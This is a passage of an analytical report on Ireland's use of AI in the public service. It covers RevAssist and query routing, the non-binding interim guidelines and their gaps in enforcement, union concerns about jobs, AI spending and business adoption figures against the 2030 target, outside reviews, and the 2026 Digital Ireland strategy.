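Global Government Forum also goes too far in writing that the selected material avoids the risk of "hallucination", where a model makes things up. Good sources reduce that risk, but the model can still misread them or combine them wrongly. Kennedy, a Revenue official, was blunter about such models in eolas Magazine: "It does not understand the question nor does it understand the answer". The links to sources are a better safeguard, if staff have time to open them during a call.

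Revenue has published more about the results of another system, which reads taxpayers' online queries and sends them to the right section. Global Government Forum reports that correct routing rose from 70% to 98%. In eolas Magazine, another official, Duffy, said it rose from 45–65% to 94–97%. Both accounts describe a large improvement, but their starting points differ, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Revenue handles about 1.5 million of these queries a year. If the model routes them all, 45,000 to 90,000 a year would still go to the wrong section, based on Duffy's figures.

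Other public bodies face harder decisions. The Department of Agriculture, Food and the Marine was developing a tool to detect errors in grant applications and shorten processing times. The department would need to count both missed errors, which cost the state money, and false alarms, which could delay farmers' payments. St Vincent's University Hospital was exploring whether AI could help with heart ultrasound scans and so reduce waiting times. This use affects patients' health directly, and under the interim guidelines it would call for expert advice and a human to make the final decision.

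### Where the procedure can fail

The guidelines are not binding. The Universidad de los Andes catalogue lists them as "not mandatory", and the January 2024 commitment is a government instruction, not a law. A public body breaks no law by skipping the canvas altogether. But officials can't safely ignore the guidelines, because parts of them restate legal duties, above all under the GDPR and the EU AI Act.

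No one seems to be responsible for checking that public bodies follow the guidelines. The interim guidelines leave responsibility with the body that uses the system and sign-off with its own senior managers. The Data Protection Commission can investigate the misuse of personal data, and the AI regulators can enforce the EU AI Act, but neither role includes checking whether an official asked if AI was needed. The Act's duties for most high-risk uses also don't apply until December 2027, so public bodies will largely supervise their own high-risk uses until then.

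Early evidence suggested that many public bodies were not ready for this. Malcolm Byrne, who was about to become chair of the parliamentary committee on AI, asked public bodies what they were doing about AI. The Irish Times' *Government departments and agencies take mixed approach to AI, survey finds* (2025) reported that many had relied on general guidance and had not written their own policies, explored the available technology or trained staff. The article appeared a week after the guidelines, so it describes the starting position and is not evidence that the guidelines failed.

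Ireland also does not appear to have a public register of the AI systems that its public bodies use. Byrne and Geoghegan had to ask bodies one by one, and most of what the public knows about RevAssist comes from interviews with officials. The EU AI Act will partly fix this by requiring public authorities to enter most high-risk uses in an EU database. That requirement won't cover a tool like RevAssist if Revenue is right to treat it as low risk. A public register would be the easiest way for outsiders to question that judgement.

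### The unions' objection

RTÉ reported that unions broadly welcomed the guidelines in May 2025 but said they paid too little attention to possible job losses. Shanahan, in *AI use in public services should prioritise public safety and trust*, writes that Fórsa, a large public service union, also wanted public safety and trust to come first.

By October 2026 the union, Fórsa, was complaining about consultation too. Its general secretary, Kevin Callinan, said that 30 organisations had contributed to the AI strategy of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the public health service, and that none of them represented workers. He added that Fórsa was not "in outright opposition to" AI (The Irish Times, *Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit*, 2026).

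The Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, answered two days later that AI would not bring about "displacement" in the public service. He urged critics to focus on the positives and announced a forum on AI's effects at work, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). Martin had already told Fórsa's conference in May that government, unions and employers should set up such a forum, RTÉ reported.

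Martin's assurance can be reconciled, if awkwardly, with Niamh Smyth's remark five days earlier that some areas "won't take as many humans", since Smyth was talking about the labour market generally and the government can decide to keep its own staff. A lot depends on what "displacement" means. If a department uses AI to process grants faster and doesn't replace people who retire, the number of jobs falls without anyone being laid off. A commitment on staff numbers or retraining, perhaps in a public pay agreement, would be easier to hold the government to.

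The unions could also rely more on the interim guidelines, which say that AI tools should never replace human capabilities and count an effect on job quality as a sign of high risk. On that reading, a manager planning to automate much of a team's work should seek expert advice first, even if the public would notice no difference.

### What has changed since May 2025

The department designed the guidelines as a "living document", according to the Law Society Gazette's *State use of AI to retain human oversight*. The Universidad de los Andes catalogue records four updates to them and links to a version dated 18 September 2025, so officials should check the date on any saved copy.

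Health and social care may soon have more specific guidance. In January 2026 the Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA), which sets standards for those services, opened a public consultation on its *Draft National Guidance for the Responsible and Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft is for managers and staff, and for patients who want to understand how AI affects their care.

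The Institute of Public Administration offers a tutorial and in-person classes on the guidelines, and the state's AI courses are free for public servants. The government expects to support all public servants in taking AI training from 2026, according to eolas Magazine. There seems to be no published total of how many people across the public service have taken AI training. In 2026 a member of parliament asked about health sector training in "AI, data literacy, or digital skills", according to the HSE's *Responses to parliamentary questions* (2026), but a single figure for all three would not show how many people had learned to use AI.

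Action 4C of the refresh promised a "safe space" for experiments with AI, but the government does not appear to have announced one. Individual departments run their own trials, such as the Department of Transport's tests under "strict controls", though a small agency without technical staff gains little from those.

In February 2026 the government promised an AI Advisory Unit for the public service and a National AI Fellowship for the public sector. Both are among the 90 commitments in the Department of the Taoiseach's *Government publishes new Digital & AI Strategy* (2026). In April the government's list in *NESC Report* still showed both as to be delivered, and by early December there was no sign that the unit had opened.

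It is harder to judge whether the promised AI fellowship programme has been set up. In November 2026 Research Ireland (2026), the state research funder, announced fellowships to help transform public services. One researcher will study how AI could help the Office of Public Works manage its knowledge, according to ADAPT (2026), the research centre where the researcher works. An AI fellowship might fund this kind of work, but the scheme has a different name and a broader purpose, so it should not count as the promised programme unless the government confirms that it is.

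Ministers have paid more attention to AI since the autumn. In October Martin planned to chair a new cabinet committee on AI (The Irish Times, *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee on regulation and impact*, 2026). A paper for a ministerial meeting in November argued that AI should lead government to rethink how it operates and should shorten waiting times (The Irish Times, *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told*, 2026).

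For now, an official in a small agency has the guidelines, the training and any help other public bodies offer. Participants in a discussion described in the Government of Ireland's *Building Blocks of Responsible AI in Public Institutions* suggested that larger bodies with more developed AI systems could guide the others. The Office of the Government Chief Information Officer is also providing reusable software, so a small agency may not have to build everything itself.

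## Measuring results through money, business adoption and outside reviews

The total cost of the AI strategy is unknown. The OECD found that the strategy has no budget of its own and that ministries pay for AI through separate programmes that often cover other technology as well. Funding can still be traced for research, the national AI hub and industrial projects.

### Traceable spending

Science Foundation Ireland, now part of Research Ireland, put €197 million into AI research from 2018 to 2023. Of this, €131 million went to its research centres and €26 million to its centres for training doctoral students. The strategy appeared in July 2021, more than halfway through the period. If the agency spent the same amount each year, only about €80 million came after the launch. The training centres date from 2019 and would have needed their share even without the strategy.

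According to the OECD, CeADAR receives about €2.95 million a year from a state programme for technology centres, in addition to its €1.9 million a year as an EU digital innovation hub. The hub funding is more likely to be a result of the strategy. But a second Irish hub, FactoryXChange, receives about €1.78 million a year without being the national AI hub, so CeADAR might well have won similar funding without that designation.

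The third sum comes from the Disruptive Technologies Innovation Fund, which supports partnerships that develop and sell new technology. The 2024 refresh puts AI's share at 44% of €370 million in grants, or €162.8 million. The OECD's figure of €162.5 million for 46 projects matches this to within rounding. The OECD's figure is about €31 million more than the Enterprise Department reported in 2023, but it counts robotics and machine learning together with AI, which may explain part of the increase.

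Spending that began before the strategy's launch in July 2021, as the fund's did, is weak evidence that the strategy had an effect. To show an effect, the government would need to publish yearly figures that rise after the launch, or name the programmes that ministers created or enlarged because of the strategy. The research total combines six years, so it cannot show whether spending rose after the launch. The sums also leave out the public service, where the OECD lists four initiatives, including staff training and pilot projects, and records the funding of each as "not reported".

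Ireland's updated digital roadmap contains 81 measures worth more than €9.24 billion, over €3.5 billion of it public money, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Ireland*. The roadmap ranges from broadband to electronic health records, and the platform gives no separate figure for AI, so this newer and much larger total doesn't show how much of the money is for AI either.

### What the 75% target counts

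Business adoption is easier to measure, because Ireland has an official survey and a 2030 target in its national digital strategy. Some official texts give the target as 75% of enterprises using AI, while others give it as 75% take-up of "AI, Cloud, and Data Analytics".

How close Ireland is to the target depends on this difference. In 2025, 73% of Irish firms paid for cloud services, such as email or file storage, according to *Digital Sustainability and Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a release by the Central Statistics Office (CSO). If any one of the three technologies is enough, a firm that pays for email but has never used AI counts towards the target, and Ireland was at most two points short. By that measure, it was already well on the way before the AI strategy began, since the CSO's *Information Society Statistics Enterprises 2021* put the share of firms buying cloud services at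 59%.

AI use alone is the fairer test of an AI strategy, and there Ireland is a long way from 75%.

### Progress since 2021

Every year, the CSO surveys about 4,000 firms with ten or more people. The table compares the results with EU averages from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

| Year | Irish firms using AI | EU average |
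|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8% | 7.7% |
| 2023 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 2024 | 15.2% | 13.5% |
| 2025 | 20.2% | 20.0% |

The share of Irish firms using AI would have to rise by about 11 percentage points a year to get from 20.2% to 75% in five years. It rose by about three points a year from 2021 to 2025, with nearly all of the increase coming after 2023, when the pace was about six points a year. At that pace, about half of firms would be using AI in 2030, and Ireland would reach 75% in about 2034.

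A straight line may be too pessimistic, because new technology often spreads slowly at first and then quickly. The target requires growth of 30% a year, and the 2025 figure was 33% higher than the 2024 one. However, the increase the year before was 88%, so proportional growth is already slowing. It also gets harder to sustain as the remaining firms are increasingly those with little use for AI or little money to spend on it. The target isn't impossible, but Ireland would have to do much better than it has so far.

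Whether Ireland meets its target for business use of AI depends mainly on small firms. In 2025, 17.2% of firms with 10 to 49 people used AI, compared with 28.6% of medium-sized firms and 57.7% of large ones, according to CSO's *Artificial Intelligence*. These percentages imply that small firms make up roughly four-fifths of the total. Even if every medium-sized and large firm used AI, about 70% of small firms would also have to use it to meet the target. The share of small firms using AI rose by about five percentage points from 12.0% in the CSO results for 2024.

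The comparison with the EU reflects worse on the government than the gap to the target does. From 2021 to 2025 the Irish figure rose by about 12 points, and so did the EU average. If the strategy had helped Irish firms unusually well, the Irish figure should have risen faster than the average. Other member states had AI strategies too, so the similar rise doesn't prove that Ireland's had no effect.

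It is also hard to reconcile with the government analysis in eolas Magazine's *Becoming a global AI hub*, which ranks Ireland among the EU leaders in AI adoption. The CSO puts Ireland on a par with the average and well behind Denmark (42.0%) and Finland (37.8%). According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the European Commission's 2026 country report lists AI adoption among the indicators on which progress needs to speed up.

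### Why other surveys give higher figures

In 2020 Eurostat asked firms whether they used any of four AI applications, such as a chatbot or a service robot. The Nomad Today reported that 23% of Irish firms said yes, the highest share in the EU. A year later the official figure was 8%. The questions were different, and it is very unlikely that two-thirds of those firms gave up AI in twelve months, so the 2020 figure is not a suitable baseline for the strategy.

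A much higher number comes from Trinity College Dublin and Microsoft Ireland. They found that only 9% of organisations did not use AI in 2025, down from half in 2024, according to eddiesnotes (2025), in *AI in the Irish Economy 2025*. That implies 91% adoption, more than four times the CSO's figure for the same year. Three differences could account for the gap:

- **Who answered.** The Trinity study covers organisations in general, including public bodies. The CSO covers businesses only, and leaves out farming, banking and insurance.
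- **Size.** Large firms and multinationals use AI far more than others, so a sample with many of them gives a high result. Size can't be the whole explanation, because even among large firms the CSO found only 58%.
- **What counts as use.** Most businesses in the Trinity study used AI through other companies' software, and employees often used free tools. A manager whose accounting package has an AI feature might say yes to one survey and no to the other.

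Microsoft also sells AI software, which gives it an interest in a high figure, but the figure may still be a fair estimate of how many organisations have some contact with AI. The CSO's series is better for tracking the 75% target because it comes from a repeated survey of a known population and has a comparable EU average. However, only 49.7% of the firms in the 2021 sample completed the survey, which excludes firms with fewer than ten people.

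Neither survey measures whether AI made firms more productive, which was the stated aim of strand 3. In 2025, firms most commonly used AI for business administration (7.8% of firms), and only 3.3% used it in production processes. A firm that has tried AI once may count the same as one that has reorganised its production around it.

### Three outside reviews

The OECD, a parliamentary committee and the National Economic and Social Council (NESC), which advises the Taoiseach, have all reviewed Irish AI policy since the refresh. They offer useful findings on what the government should do next, but none of them audited the strategy's actions.

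The OECD's 2025 country note is the closest thing to an outside review of the strategy. The OECD surveyed and interviewed member states in 2024 on how they were carrying out the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI, so the note measured Ireland against a European plan and relied heavily on what officials reported. It found policy "adapting to emerging challenges" and a wide range of support for research and business, but many sector-specific AI projects were still pilots and few were in climate action. Three years after the launch, that was a modest result for a strategy that had promised a "step change" in both business and public services. The note makes almost no recommendations for the government to respond to.

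The Oireachtas committee on AI worked from public hearings. Its first interim report, in December 2025, drew on seven meetings and made 85 recommendations on regulation, public engagement, the effects on different sectors and fundamental rights, according to William Fry's *Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence Publishes 85 Recommendations*. That is more than twice the number of actions in the refresh. Hearings can reveal problems that departments leave out of their own reports, but they can't show how common those problems are. The long list also lets ministers adopt the easiest recommendations and ignore the rest. To hold ministers to account for the full list, the committee would need a response to each recommendation.

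NESC took a broader approach in April 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026) focuses less on what AI can do than on what it should do, for whom and under what conditions. The report has five priority areas: responsible and strategic adoption, trustworthy and ethical practice, anticipatory governance (preparing for problems before they arrive), AI literacy, and public legitimacy. Its main message is that Ireland has a "critical window of opportunity" (NESC, *Council Report No.173*, 2026) to put foundations in place in skills, governance, infrastructure and public trust.

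These are close to the subjects of the 2021 strands. Almost three years after the Enterprise Department spoke of "building blocks", the state's own advisers were still asking for foundations. The department has a partial excuse, since generative AI created needs that nobody had planned for in 2021. NESC expects AI to take time to become fully embedded, but the share of Irish firms using AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, so there may be less time than its report implies.

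The Government of Ireland welcomed NESC's report on the day it came out and listed promises from the 2026 strategy, many of which, it said, address the five priority areas. The strategy was ten weeks old by then, so the list shows where the government and NESC happened to agree, but not which of NESC's proposed actions ministers accept.

### What the 2026 strategy takes over

The 2026 strategy, "Digital Ireland – Connecting our People, Securing our Future", is much wider than the earlier AI plans. Its 20 objectives and 90 deliverables also cover broadband, cyber security and children's safety online. The Department of the Taoiseach leads the strategy, and the Cabinet Committee on the Economy, Trade and Competitiveness oversees it.

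The change of lead department addresses a weakness, since bodies other than the Enterprise Department had completed almost none of their actions by 2023. The Taoiseach's department is better placed to press other departments for results. But the same officials must now divide their attention between AI, 5G, subsea cables and age limits for social media.

Department of the Taoiseach's *Executive Summary* (2026) lists 18 key AI deliverables. Several return to subjects from the 2024 refresh:

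| 2024 action | 2026 version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 3A: study of AI's effects on key sectors | Strategy for AI adoption by sector | Moves from research to targets |
| 3C: AI campaign for small and medium-sized firms | AI and digital awareness and literacy campaign for the same firms | Much the same promise |
| 3F: "examine options" for CeADAR | Expand CeADAR | Firmer |
| 3H: regulatory sandbox | Regulatory sandbox for smaller firms and start-ups | Same promise, narrower focus |
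| 6C: AI guidelines for teachers | AI toolkits and professional training for teachers | Adds practical help |
| 7A: review of high-performance computing | National computing infrastructure, including the CASPIr supercomputer | Moves from review to construction |
| 7C: assessment of cybersecurity risks from AI | National AI Cyber Risk Assessment | Much the same promise |

A new promise on the same subject doesn't prove that the old one failed. For example, a strategy for each sector is a sensible next step after a study of the sectors. But the campaign, the sandbox and the cyber assessment look like the same products under a new heading, so they shouldn't be counted twice when comparing the two documents. The 18 do not include the map of Irish AI research or the expert group on women in AI careers, both of which the refresh had dropped, or the "safe space" for public servants to experiment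 with AI.

The new Observatory for Business AI Readiness could improve the evidence, as it is to collect information on how Irish firms use AI. It would be most useful if it kept the CSO's question and added what the CSO leaves out, such as how often firms use AI and whether it saves them money. If it uses another definition of adoption, its figures will not be comparable with the existing ones.

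The strategy adds some dates and numbers, but most concern digital services in general. By 2030, all key public services are to be digital and people are to use them online 90% of the time. A national electronic prescribing service is due by 2028 and the digitisation of health records by 2032, two years after the strategy ends. For AI, the summary promises "ambitious sectoral targets" and milestones, which the government has yet to set in the separate strategy for business. The summary doesn't repeat the 75% target.

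It is also unclear whether the earlier AI strategy is still in force. The Government of Ireland's *Digital Ireland* calls the 2026 document an "updated National Digital & AI Strategy", which suggests that it replaces the earlier one. But neither that page nor the launch notice says that it replaces "AI – Here for Good" or cancels the 35 actions of the refresh. In practice the new document has taken over, because it has the leadership and the newer commitments. The uncertainty matters most for actions that the new document leaves out, since the Enterprise Department could drop them without ever reporting them as unfinished.

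At least two of the 18 key AI deliverables had been delivered by mid-October 2026. The AI Office opened in July, and the government held its international AI summit in Dublin on 14 October, as Anglo Celt's *Ireland building an 'AI-ready nation'* (2026) reported. Both had outside deadlines, because EU law required Ireland to have a working system of oversight and the summit had to take place during Ireland's six-month presidency of the Council of the EU. Most of the remaining deliverables have no such deadline.

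### The Cabinet committee on AI

Micheál Martin planned to chair a Cabinet committee on AI that would cover regulation and the technology's effects. He took the plans to ministers on 13 October 2026, the day before the summit, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026).

The economy committee was already overseeing the 2026 strategy, so the new committee could either strengthen that oversight or make it less clear. A committee devoted to AI has more time to ask why a deliverable is late. It can also take up matters that fit poorly under trade and competitiveness, such as the unions' fears about public service jobs. But unless ministers formally move the AI deliverables to it, the two committees will share responsibility for them. The November paper on AI in public service reform is an early example of AI work spreading across government. It was due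 to go to a Cabinet committee, The Irish Times reported, but the work falls mainly to the Public Expenditure Department.
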